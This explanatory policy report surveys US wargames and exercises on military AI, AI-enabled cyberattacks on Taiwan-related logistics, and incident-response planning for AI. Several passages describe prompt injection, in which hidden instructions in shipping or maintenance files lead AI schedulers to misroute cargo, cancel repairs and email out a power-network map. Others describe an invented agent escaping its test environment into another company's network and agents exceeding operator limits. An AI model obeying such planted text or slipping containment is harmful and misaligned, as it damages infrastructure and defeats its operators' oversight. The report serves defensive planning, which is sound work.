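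The later games don't test RAND's conclusion about speed. In both, the accident happens between moves and the players then have time to talk, so machines never escalate against each other while leaders try to catch up. The idea of such a "flash war" still rests mainly on theory and comparisons with financial markets. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more sceptical, arguing that human decisions remain central and that what each side knows about the other's AI can influence escalation.

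### What Americans and Chinese have rehearsed together

None of these games shows how Chinese officials would react, but unofficial dialogues have included Chinese experts. Diplomats call these Track 2 dialogues, in contrast to official Track 1 talks. Participants are usually academics and former officials, who can speak more freely than government representatives and then brief their old colleagues.

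DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a role-play from one series of Track 2 meetings. One country's weapon hits another country's aircraft and kills the pilot. The countries had invented names, such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. Players had to convince the other side that an algorithm had made a mistake and that nobody had meant to attack.

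In a simulated crisis reported by DefenseScoop, American and Chinese participants found that neither side would believe the other's claim that an AI weapons incident was an accident. A former senior US official who took part said this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles. The group then discussed testing standards and transparency, since a government can explain an accident more convincingly if it has already shown how it tests its weapons. DefenseScoop doesn't name the organiser or quote any Chinese participants, so its account of what they learned comes only from the American side.

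The participants also disagreed about how safe a weapon should be. According to the former official, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 per cent and asked whether that would mean "One dead American?" The remark may have been a joke, but it shows why a promise to use only "safe" weapons means little until both countries agree on a safety level and how to measure it.

The dialogue then turned to accident investigations. Neither country would let the other inspect its military, so the group worked on standards that each could apply to itself. An investigation might follow a death or the loss of a major asset such as a tank or ship. The military would have to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the problem. In December 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described model testing practices developed over nearly two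 years of discussion among US, Chinese and other experts (CNAS, 2024). The subject, timing and participants suggest that these practices came from the same dialogue series.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held the best-known dialogue since October 2019. Early meetings covered off-limits targets and data for AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. By the ninth meeting, in Munich, the two teams were discussing the first terms of a shared glossary, including "autonomy" and "autonomous weapons" (Brookings). An agreement to limit autonomous weapons is useless if each country thinks the term covers only the other's systems. These meetings appear to have produced no public after-action report of a simulated crisis, so they are hard to compare with the Thailand group's role-play.

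Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) concludes that mutual interest, not trust, has kept the dialogue going, because both governments recognise that AI could cause unintended escalation. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the talks with preparing the ground for a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. Someone from the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that Track 2 talks had helped put AI on the agenda of the two presidents' 2023 summit. Both claims are plausible, but they come from people who want the dialogues to continue.

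Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has run a parallel series with European experts. The participants first sorted the risks into categories, then gradually moved on to scenarios, including unintended escalation. They also looked for confidence-building measures, which are steps that make each side's behaviour easier to predict.

### Whether a hotline would help

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). This could become the channel that RAND's players wanted in Robot Insurgency. The two sides also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and talks on AI in November. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree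 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes them more broadly as a dialogue on AI risks and benefits (*Urgent*, 2026).

An accident with an AI weapon could be handled through either the AI channel or the military one. Officials should decide in advance which to use, because two offices giving slightly different explanations would look as if they were hiding something.

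Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, questions the value of an AI hotline because earlier crisis channels between Washington and Beijing had problems. It expects more from expert dialogues that simulate incidents.

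The Thailand role-play supports some of this scepticism. A government can use a hotline to say that a shooting was accidental, but a guilty government would say the same. To be believed, an innocent government also has to do something a guilty one would be reluctant to do, such as withdrawing the ships involved, switching off the weapon across the fleet or sharing the system's records. The Stanford results fit this reasoning, since players reacted to what China did after the accident. A hotline is still worth its small cost because it lets a government announce such steps before the other side retaliates.

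### Limits on autonomy and the case for faster weapons

Governments could also try to prevent the accident by requiring human approval before a weapon fires. Yang reported in the South China Morning Post that Robin Geiss, head of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, thinks a global convention on military AI is unlikely soon and recommends practical dialogue. Such a rule would also be hard to verify, because a ship looks the same from outside whether its defences wait for approval or fire automatically.

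A country can still limit its own weapons to reduce the risk of starting a war by accident, but waiting for human approval takes time. In the Stanford briefing, full autonomy increased combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent, and the allies in RAND's game lost the initiative while people made decisions. Both results come from invented scenarios, but a real commander facing a missile attack would have a similar choice between acting quickly and waiting for approval.

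Supporters of faster AI argue that a weapon that fires automatically may prevent a war. Keating describes a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which President Kennedy programs ships to fire automatically on any Soviet vessel that crosses the blockade of Cuba. If Moscow believed him, it might turn its ships around. Kennedy would be like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. But the threat works only if the system makes no mistakes and the opponent knows exactly what will trigger it. In RAND's game, China observed the allies' fully autonomous missile defences but continued its campaign.

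James Acton, a nuclear policy expert quoted by Keating, warns that if AI allowed the United States to win a war over Taiwan quickly, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Better American weapons could therefore make China less likely to start a war but more dangerous once one had begun.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) gives some support for responding firmly to China. A human-led team and an AI-led team each played the US National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis. China invaded Taiwan when it faced the more cautious AI team but backed down against the humans, who escorted ships through its blockade and called its attack on a US satellite an act of war. But the humans also showed restraint by refusing to authorise force to defend two groups of outlying islands. One game against each team is not enough to show that the humans' approach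 caused China to back down. Even if it did, people chose that approach, so the result is poor evidence for handing decisions to machines.

Autonomous weapons may also add less military strength than their supporters hope. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, Holliday et al., 2026) reports on an Atlantic Council wargame about using long-range underwater drones against a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The drones showed promise for surveillance, clearing mines and attacking in narrow passages, but were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. The organisers judged that large numbers of them would be useful but not decisive.

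CNAS (2026) argues that the United States must adopt military AI faster while keeping it under human control. One way to do both would be to let ships shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require a person to approve fire at anything that might have people on board. Missile defence, where speed matters most, would stay fast. A software error could still waste an interceptor or hit an airliner mistaken for a missile, but the system would no longer be authorised to fire on its own at the fishing boats in the Stanford scenario.

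## What happens in exercises on AI-enabled cyberattacks by China?

Other exercises begin with China deliberately attacking computer networks, whereas in the warship games an AI weapon started the crisis by accident. In some cases, China attacks to keep American forces from reaching Taiwan in time. The players know or strongly suspect who the attacker is, so they can concentrate on what to protect and how forcefully to retaliate.

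These exercises assume that AI will make cyberattacks matter more in conflicts than they have so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) reviews why publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategists' expectations. He identifies three characteristics that have confined most of these operations to tactical uses and examines how AI is likely to change each one, though to different degrees.

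### RAND's Cyber Surprise

In Cyber Surprise, the RAND scenario that Girven had listed for a future report, China suddenly fields an AI system that overwhelms American cyber defences. According to a secondhand summary, six groups had played it by March 2026. Accounts of the players' views come from that summary rather than a RAND after-action report, so they deserve less weight than the findings of Robot Insurgency.

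Mitre had raised a similar idea with senators, asking what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent. A system with that much labour could find and exploit flaws faster than people could fix them. In Cyber Surprise, China has this kind of advantage.

The players reportedly leaned towards a forceful response. They considered acquiring the Chinese system, disrupting it, or building an American one to match it.

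To acquire the system, American spies would have to steal its parameters from a network that is presumably among China's best guarded. If nobody noticed the theft, American defenders could run the copy against their own networks and fix the vulnerabilities it found. But they would need enough chips to run it and people who understood it. A theft that took six months would also be too late for a President who needed advice that night.

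Disrupting the Chinese system could bring faster relief from the attacks, but software is easy to copy, so destroying one data centre would achieve little if China kept the parameters in another. In a cyberattack, American hackers would also face the system that had just beaten American defences, while a missile strike on a Chinese data centre would be an act of war. China would also have a reason to use the system immediately if it expected to lose it soon.

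Matching the system could take longest, unless an American company already had something close to it, which is plausible. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026) cites assessments that China already has AI models with cyber abilities like those of the newest American ones, or will in just under a year. It argues that AI could help American defenders find weaknesses and recover from attacks at machine speed, provided that government and industry coordinate. The government would have to use an American system on American networks to get this benefit, because using it only to threaten China might deter Beijing but would not repair any damage at home.

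The scenario probably explains some of the preference for force. Predd and colleagues found that players of Two Moonshots who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, and Cyber Surprise presents such an advantage as fact. Players might have been more patient if the system had broken into a few hundred networks and nobody knew whether it could do so again.

The players also had to decide whether to disclose what the United States knew. If the government warned the owners of power stations and banks, they could start making repairs, but China might work out how the Americans had learned about the system and cut off that source. Officials could get most of the benefit by publishing the flaws and the repairs without explaining how they found them. This works less well if only the Chinese system could have found those flaws, because the list itself would then reveal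 the source.

The United States would also have reasons to disclose its intelligence to allies. They run networks that American forces depend on, and they may have seen parts of the attack that the United States has not. They would also be reluctant to support a forceful response based on intelligence they could not examine. But sharing it with more governments makes a leak more likely, so the United States would need to decide which allies had to know enough to act and which needed only the fixes for their networks.

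### Congress against Red Kraken

The CSIS war game of 21 July 2026 dealt with a less extreme attack. Defense One names five of the players: the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul, and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. McCaul, a former chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, led the members who took part.

In the scenario, China holds a huge military exercise around Taiwan in summer 2027. China doesn't call it a blockade, but its forces effectively quarantine the island, and American officials can't tell whether an invasion will follow. US intelligence suspects that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would use to deploy. Some attacks cause immediate disruption, while others seem designed to preserve access for later. According to Defense One, members had to decide which networks to defend first,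 how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving US forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. The date is not a forecast, since US spy agencies had assessed earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade in 2027.

The two sides placed tokens on ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned AI and the data it uses: stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, software that optimises logistics, and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. Jensen and Harding describe three moves.

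| Move | What members defended | What the AI attacker targeted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mixture of traditional infrastructure and AI systems | West Coast ports | Ports disrupted for about three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running |
| 2 | Major transport hubs, but not key commercial services | Ports again, plus logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers and terminals | Disruption of the commercial logistics on which the military depends |
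| 3 | A broad range of targets | Undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo | Corruption of the information used for decisions |

A delay of a few days matters because troops and munitions have to reach a port before they can sail. Jensen and Harding explain that congestion at a few terminals can spread to trucks, rail schedules and warehouses, and can distract leaders who are trying to work out whether a war has begun. They judged the attacker's success mainly by how much time it gained for China rather than by permanent damage.

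The third and final move could be harder to detect than the first two. A port shutdown is obvious to everyone there, but if an attacker hides a false instruction in a shipping document, an AI scheduler might send ammunition to the wrong terminal while every screen shows normal operations. Defense One, relying on the pre-game summary, describes this move as a prompt injection. Jensen and Harding describe a broader attack on training data, the permissions of automated workflows and the process people use to approve decisions.

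### How much the rules decided

The game resembles a Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide fixed forces among several battlefields. Red Kraken, the AI agent that played China, appears to have chosen its targets after seeing the members' defences, which is a large advantage. Jensen and Harding don't give the number of tokens. If each side had 30 and the members put three on every target, the attacker would need six to win one, so it could win five of the ten. If the members instead put six on each of five targets and none on the rest, the attacker could win six targets, using 15 tokens on the five undefended ones and nine on a defended one.

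However the members divided their 30 tokens, such an attacker could take at least five targets. To be sure of losing none, they would need 28 tokens on each target, or 280 in all, more than nine times what the attacker had. We can therefore infer little about the members' judgement from the gaps that Red Kraken found. A defender who can't protect everything should also make each loss less damaging, for example by preparing to run a port by hand.

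Spreading defences evenly is best only if all the targets are equally valuable. If a closed port would delay the deployment by a week and a closed road by an hour, members should have accepted losses on the roads to protect the ports. The game was most useful for making them argue about how much each target was worth.

Jensen and Harding also say the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but they don't report comparing its choices with those of Chinese officers or human experts on China. They note that Red Kraken's attacks resembled those of Volt Typhoon and Silk Typhoon, two Chinese hacking groups. Some resemblance is unsurprising, because CSIS had trained the agent on more than 150 documented Chinese operations. The training data may also lack China's most successful methods, since operations are documented only if someone discovers them. CSIS could test the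 agent by leaving the most recent operations out of its training and checking whether it predicts them.

### What McCaul and CSIS recommended

McCaul's conclusions, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published from an interview with Inside Cybersecurity, go well beyond what happened in the game. The idea of an agent that plays a foreign power impressed him, but he was not sure the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of such agents. He also wanted to explore including cyber weapons in American arms sales and military financing for other countries. He called Taiwan "ill-prepared" for a conflict, militarily and in cybersecurity.

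The first conclusion comes from watching the agent at work. The game provides no evidence for the last one, because the ten targets concerned American transport and logistics, and no published account mentions anyone playing Taiwan. McCaul may still be right about Taiwan's weakness, but he made the remark straight after a war game, so people could easily mistake it for one of the game's findings. Lawson has a related complaint, that news media treat invented cyber disasters as evidence of the threat.

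McCaul also called for a decisive American lead in AI. Before the game he told the other members China was three to five months behind, but in the committee's statement he said it was "no longer months behind us". The members had tokens to spend on defence but not on a faster AI programme, so the game could not show how much a larger lead would have helped.

Jensen and Harding recommend protecting the software behind military logistics as well as the ports themselves. Of their recommendations, this one follows most closely from what happened in the exercise, because Red Kraken moved to that software when members left it exposed. They want CISA and other agencies to map the commercial software, cloud providers and AI systems that support mobilisation. They want federal contracts to then require backups that nobody can alter, a tested way to restore an earlier version of an AI model, limits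 on what AI agents may do, and procedures for working by hand.

Other recommendations are less closely tied to the game and would have been reasonable without it. Jensen and Harding support a lasting renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress has kept in force through short extensions. They also support the PILLAR Act, which would extend cybersecurity grants for state and local governments through fiscal year 2035, and suggest that these grants could reward ports for investing in their own protection. CSIS stands to benefit from another of its proposals, that Congress test draft bills against an AI attacker with the help of think tanks like CSIS.

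### The Army's exercises with technology companies

The Office of the Principal Cyber Advisor hosted the April 2026 exercise, a half-day event at the Pentagon. Executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks attended, according to the U.S. Army. The Army wanted advice on what to buy and how to use it. The executives discussed how AI agents could help the Army withstand continuous cyberattacks.

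Axios reports that much of the discussion was about new AI models that find software flaws quickly, and how the Army could use the same tools to defend itself. Participants also considered deception, such as luring an enemy's AI agents into a trap and manipulating them. This could take fewer resources than blocking every attack, but it depends on the enemy's agents being easier to fool than the Army's own.

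After the exercise, the Army planned to begin fielding and testing "two potential units" of agentic AI tools, software that can carry out tasks with little supervision. Army Cyber Command intended to try new tools in its own laboratory before formally procuring them. Axios names no product and reports no purchase. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, told reporters that the Army could adapt what companies already had instead of starting from scratch.

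Companies that sell cyber defences were helping the Army decide which defences it needed, and they had little reason to suggest fewer products. But Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told reporters that he had written down 19 things and "none of them are a product", according to Breaking Defense. He was more concerned with staff, organisation and how much risk the Army should accept when it uses AI agents.

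Eubank thinks the Army will fall behind if AI only assists people. The case for letting agents act alone is strong for quick, reversible actions such as isolating an infected laptop, but much weaker when an agent might mistake unusual traffic for an attack and cut off a headquarters in the middle of an operation. The Army could decide task by task, based on how much damage a wrong decision would do and how fast someone could undo it. The exercise covered which processes the Army might eventually automate fully, but no published account lists them.

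### RAND's questions for choosing a response

Officials in all these exercises have to choose among tools that belong to different departments. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, offer a structured approach for cases in which AI becomes able to plan and carry out cyberattacks. They start from the position that nobody knows exactly what such AI will be able to do or when, but that malicious actors will use it. Their guiding questions cover seven areas of policy. For the crisis in Cyber Surprise, questions in those areas might look like this:

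| Area | A question officials might ask |
|---|---|
| Private-sector engagement | Which companies can repair the flaws, and what do they need to know? |
| Diplomacy | Which allies must agree before the United States acts? |
| Law enforcement | Can prosecutors seize servers that the attackers use on American soil? |
| Finance | Would sanctions reach the people who run the system? |
| Commerce | Does the system depend on chips that export controls could stop? |
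| Military | Could an attack disable every copy? |
| Intelligence | What would the United States lose by revealing its source? |

Working through such a list would make a group that favours force less likely to overlook a slower measure, or to choose an attack before asking whether copies of the system exist. The President would still have to decide what to do. A long list takes time to work through in an emergency, so officials would do best to answer the questions about law, suppliers and allies beforehand and leave only those about the particular attack for the crisis.

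Hodgson and colleagues also recommend continuing to wargame scenarios, giving the government more AI experts and better access to AI, strengthening critical infrastructure, and using AI responsibly in cyber defence. Players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency felt they lacked similar AI expertise, although all three projects come from RAND.

### Which networks to defend first

The exercises differ on this question partly because their designers included different networks. The members of Congress spread their defences over transport and AI systems, while the Army looked only at its own networks. In three earlier CSIS cyber wargames, described in a report republished by the website The Republic of Agora (2025), participants faced simultaneous crises at home and abroad and agreed that recovery at home had to come first. But in the scenario involving China, they were eager to leave that work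 to domestic agencies.

Even when everyone agrees that recovery at home is the priority, the most senior people can still spend their time on China. A plan would have to put a named official in charge of recovery, with the authority to demand help from the armed forces when recovery and the response to China compete for the same specialists.

The deployment and civilian services could easily compete for repair teams, because the team that can restore a port's computers in a day may also be the one that a city needs to restore its water supply. The July game didn't force members to choose between them, because the ten targets that Jensen and Harding list don't include hospitals, electricity or water. The House committee's statement does mention attacks on utilities, however. Volt Typhoon has had access to American energy and water systems as well as transport, so a future version of the game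 could add energy and water to test whether members would still put the deployment first.

Military value alone is a poor guide to which targets most need defending. A port matters less if ships can use another one. If every shipper depends on a small software company, that company may matter a lot. Officials would need to know how long each service could be unavailable before the harm became serious, and whether people could do the work another way. The mapping that Jensen and Harding recommend would provide some of this information. Without it, players tend to protect the targets they can easily picture, which may be why members covered the transport hubs and left the commercial services exposed.

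### When a response deters and when it escalates

Booth and Reddie (2026) point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that the most successful deterrent threats leave no evidence, because the attack never happens. Wargame organisers can get around this by asking the opposing player why they did not attack. But nobody plays China in RAND's format, so even if all six groups in Cyber Surprise had chosen force, the exercise could not have shown whether Beijing would back down.

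CSIS's July exercise included an opponent, but Jensen and Harding don't report what members decided about moving US forces or whether that decision affected Red Kraken. They list escalation risk among the factors future exercises should vary. Participants in CSIS's earlier games disagreed about sharp retaliation. The researchers predicted that in further games, players would choose a strong military response only after many deaths, and that fear of rapid escalation would restrain them more against a near-equal like China than against Iran. Those games would vary the death toll, the certainty of attribution and the opponent's strength one at a time.

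If the predictions are right, China has an incentive to cause disruption without killing many people. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* that the organisers of another exercise worried about attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting an open military conflict. A threat to retaliate for mass casualties would not deter such attacks.

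Experts disagree about whether the United States should hit back harder at this level. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the country lacks the defences and credible deterrent it needs, and should impose costs on Chinese hacking operations. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Snyder (2026) accepts that disrupting an adversary's operations may impose costs but doubts that it will bring long-term stability. Both could be right, because an American operation might deprive China of servers and months of work but also convince it that it needs better hackers.

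In a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese network defenders may see a retaliatory hack meant to switch something off as preparation for war. The danger is greatest if the network also carries military orders, because Chinese commanders might fear losing control of their forces and act early. Retaliation is less likely to escalate the crisis if it avoids such networks and if Beijing can see what would make the attacks stop.

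Faster recovery carries much less of this risk. Red Kraken gained three to five days by attacking the ports. If port operators could restore service in one day, the same attack would gain China much less, and a backup computer in California would give Chinese commanders no reason to feel threatened. Ferren and colleagues also call for more resilient networks. Resilience wouldn't stop China from stealing secrets, and it might not be enough against a system as powerful as the one in Cyber Surprise, but it would help whether or not Beijing could be deterred.

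## What did the US exercises on AI security incidents produce?

CISA's two exercises on AI security incidents led to the public *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The exercises were about how information from affected companies would move. When attackers hit ports, railways or power companies, the government depends on those companies to report what they see.

CISA, created in 2018, protects federal networks and helps operators of power grids, water utilities and other critical infrastructure defend their own networks, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). It has mostly relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. Since 2021 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) has worked with companies, other agencies and foreign governments to plan for threats, analyse attacks in progress and publish advice. Cybersecurity Dive reports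 that JCDC has also coordinated the government's response to major incidents as they happened.

### The two exercises

JCDC led the first exercise, a four-hour session of three modules at Microsoft's offices in June 2024. The players included staff from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and several security companies, as well as the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Justice. In CISA's announcement, Sandy Reback of Palo Alto Networks, one of the security companies, said the exercise simulated the compromise of a critical AI system.

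Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the incident explored "threats we are seeing now". The players therefore faced a more ordinary problem than the players in RAND's games did. CISA wanted to learn how companies would respond to a multi-stage incident, what information they and the government would need from each other, and where their response plans were weak.

The exercise helped CISA and the companies learn whom to contact at each other's organizations during an AI incident. Romans also told FedScoop that it was meant to give new and experienced AI companies a common vocabulary. These gains were modest but immediately useful, since an analyst who already knows whom to call at a cloud provider could save hours during an attack.

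Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, hosted the second exercise, where AI companies and infrastructure operators tested the draft playbook. According to CISA, about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. CISA published the finished playbook but no after-action report, so outsiders can't tell which passages changed because of the exercises.

Lucas, a participant, praises how CISA ran the exercise in *Thoughts* but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem. The companies in a group like JCDC may be one another's customers, suppliers and competitors, and the Department of Justice has a different mission and powers from the Pentagon. Lucas suggests that companies may already have enough channels for sharing but hold back because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits.

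This seems right, because most of the benefit of a report goes to others. A company that discloses a flaw in its AI service helps its rivals check theirs, but risks losing customers or attracting a regulator's attention. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, many companies worried about sharing details with federal agencies after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier. A tabletop exercise is a poor way to measure this reluctance, because companies don't risk losing customers when they disclose an invented breach.

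### What the playbook asks companies to do

CISA published the playbook in January 2025 for companies that provide, develop or use AI. It explains how JCDC's partners can share information about incidents and about vulnerabilities that attackers may not have exploited yet, and what CISA may do with that information.

Partners report through JCDC, and anyone else can use CISA's public reporting service. CISA can then compare a report with others, warn organisations that face the same threat, publish defensive advice or bring companies and agencies together to respond. Under the playbook, reporting is voluntary and has no deadline, and CISA doesn't promise to take any particular action in return.

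CISA's playbook is mainly a guide to sharing information rather than a full crisis plan, and it gives nobody the power to order a company to switch off an AI system. That was probably necessary to get so many companies to help write it.

A separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, would make some reporting compulsory, but the duty to report depends on a detailed rule from CISA. Under that rule, critical infrastructure companies would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA was expected to finalize the rule in September (SC Media, 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*), but in November the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

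CISA has meanwhile improved the form that companies use to report incidents voluntarily. It now asks them to describe the attacker's methods in more detail, using a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, reports that the new form also cuts duplicate questions and should help analysts decide which reports to read first. If five utilities describe the same method in the same terms, an analyst is much more likely to notice that one attacker is behind all five incidents.

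### What counts as an AI security incident

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has tampered with a system or its data, and availability means that the system works when people need it. The harm can be imminent, so an attack can count as an incident before it succeeds.

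In all of these cases, the AI is the target. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) adopt the playbook's definition for attacks on AI, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. They propose a second category, "AI-induced incidents", for harm caused by people misusing AI or by AI malfunctioning.

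In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) introduced a narrower term, the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", but the label doesn't imply that a system surpasses people, because *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the term the government now prefers. In a control incident, an AI agent breaks the limits its operator has set by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. The agent can do this without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery.

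The table applies the three definitions to five invented cases.

| Case | Attack on AI (playbook) | AI-induced incident (Raunak and Cihon) | Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy steals a company's AI model | Yes | No | No |
| A hidden instruction in an email tricks an AI agent into deleting files | Yes | No | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| Criminals use a working AI model to break into a hospital | No, unless they reach an AI system there | Yes, as misuse | No, because the agent obeyed its operator |
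| An agent under test breaks into another company without being told to | Doubtful | Yes, as a malfunction | Yes |
| An AI system misreads a sensor and shuts down a water pump | Doubtful, because nobody attacked it | Yes, as a malfunction | Only if it broke a limit set by its operator |

The second and fourth cases may look identical at first. An engineer sees an agent doing something nobody at the company asked for, but doesn't know whether it read a hidden instruction, which would make the event an attack on AI, or acted unprompted, which would make it a control incident. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks.

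In-Q-Tel's much broader definition covers any event in which undesirable or unexpected AI behaviour causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition works better for deciding whether to raise the alarm, because the engineer can apply it without knowing the cause. The narrower definitions are more useful later, when officials decide who should investigate and which repairs to make.

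Lucas questions whether AI incidents need separate treatment. He sees AI as a technique that many fields will use, and he thinks their existing ways of handling incidents are robust enough to adapt. CISA's experience with attackers who use AI partly supports him. The agency reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it has responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. The agents made attacks faster and more numerous but didn't change the attackers' basic methods or the weaknesses they exploited. CISA therefore mainly recommends familiar measures: taking unnecessary systems off the internet, installing security updates promptly and limiting what each account can do.

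The argument is weaker for control incidents. Investigators of an ordinary break-in try to find out who the intruders were and how they entered. But when the intruder is a developer's own AI agent, the developer is responsible for it, holds most of the evidence and may have more copies running.

### An invented incident, step by step

Suppose a regional power company schedules repairs with an AI assistant bought from a supplier. An attacker hides an instruction in a contractor's maintenance file. When the assistant reads the file, it starts cancelling urgent repairs and emails a map of the power network to an outside address.

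At six in the morning, a dispatcher notices that the day's most important jobs have disappeared. Someone has tampered with the assistant's behaviour and obtained a confidential map. Under the playbook's definition, the company can recognise this as a security incident even though the lights are still on.

The company then has to decide whom to tell. It will probably call the supplier first, and the supplier may want to keep the problem quiet until it has a fix. The playbook gives both companies a way to inform CISA. If neither uses it, other customers of the same supplier may not learn about the attack until their own repairs start to disappear.

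If the power company does report, CISA can ask whether anyone else has seen something similar and warn other utilities. To do this well, it needs to know who else uses the assistant. Only the supplier has the full list, and it may refuse to share it. RAND's players had a similar problem in Robot Insurgency when they wanted to shut down infected machines but didn't know where the machines were.

The company must also decide whether to switch the assistant off, and if it does, somebody has to schedule repairs without it. Advice on sharing information doesn't help much with these problems. In-Q-Tel recommends that before organisations start using an AI system, they write a short-term containment plan for what to do with the system while they look for the cause of a failure. The power company's plan might include a printed list of crews and give a manager the authority to use it.

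Suppose instead that there was no attacker. The supplier was testing a new agent, which got out of its test environment on its own and entered the power company's network. To the power company this looks like an ordinary break-in, and it can report it as one. But the company most needs to know whether the agent is still running, whether it has left copies behind and what it was trying to do. Only the supplier can answer these questions, and a supplier reading the playbook's definition could reasonably conclude that its own AI system had not been attacked and that it had nothing to report.

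The October 2026 guidance is much more useful at this point. It advises companies that train and test agents to build ways of stopping them quickly, keep evidence, and check that an agent is properly contained before restarting it. It includes separate practices for coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. It also covers near misses, so the supplier would have had a reason to act even if it had caught the agent while it was escaping. According to Johnson, the guidance calls for senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

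The guidance is voluntary too, and NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The power company does neither, so it would have to reach someone at the supplier at six in the morning and rely on the supplier having followed the guidance, including the practice on telling affected parties.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies run drills for control incidents. A good drill would withhold the cause and give the players only the dispatcher's first observation. They would then have to choose between the two procedures, or start both, before they knew whether an attacker existed.

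### What happened to the playbook

CISA called the playbook a "living document" when it was released, and Jen Easterly, its director at the time, promised regular updates. CISA does not appear to have published a revised version, announced a third exercise or described an incident in which companies used the playbook. Companies may have used it privately, since incident reports are usually confidential, but there is no public evidence on whether it has led anyone to report sooner.

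In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said it wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to help make AI part of the standards, working methods and equipment of incident response teams, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The equipment would include "fly-away kits", which a team can take to the site of an emergency. The administration also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the centres through which banks and energy companies exchange warnings, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

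IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* explains that the plan asked CISA to update its general *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks*, which are separate from the AI playbook, to cover AI. Agencies' security chiefs were to consult officials responsible for AI about the changes. Adding AI to the general playbooks makes sense because a response team that finds a strange program on its network will open the instructions it always uses.

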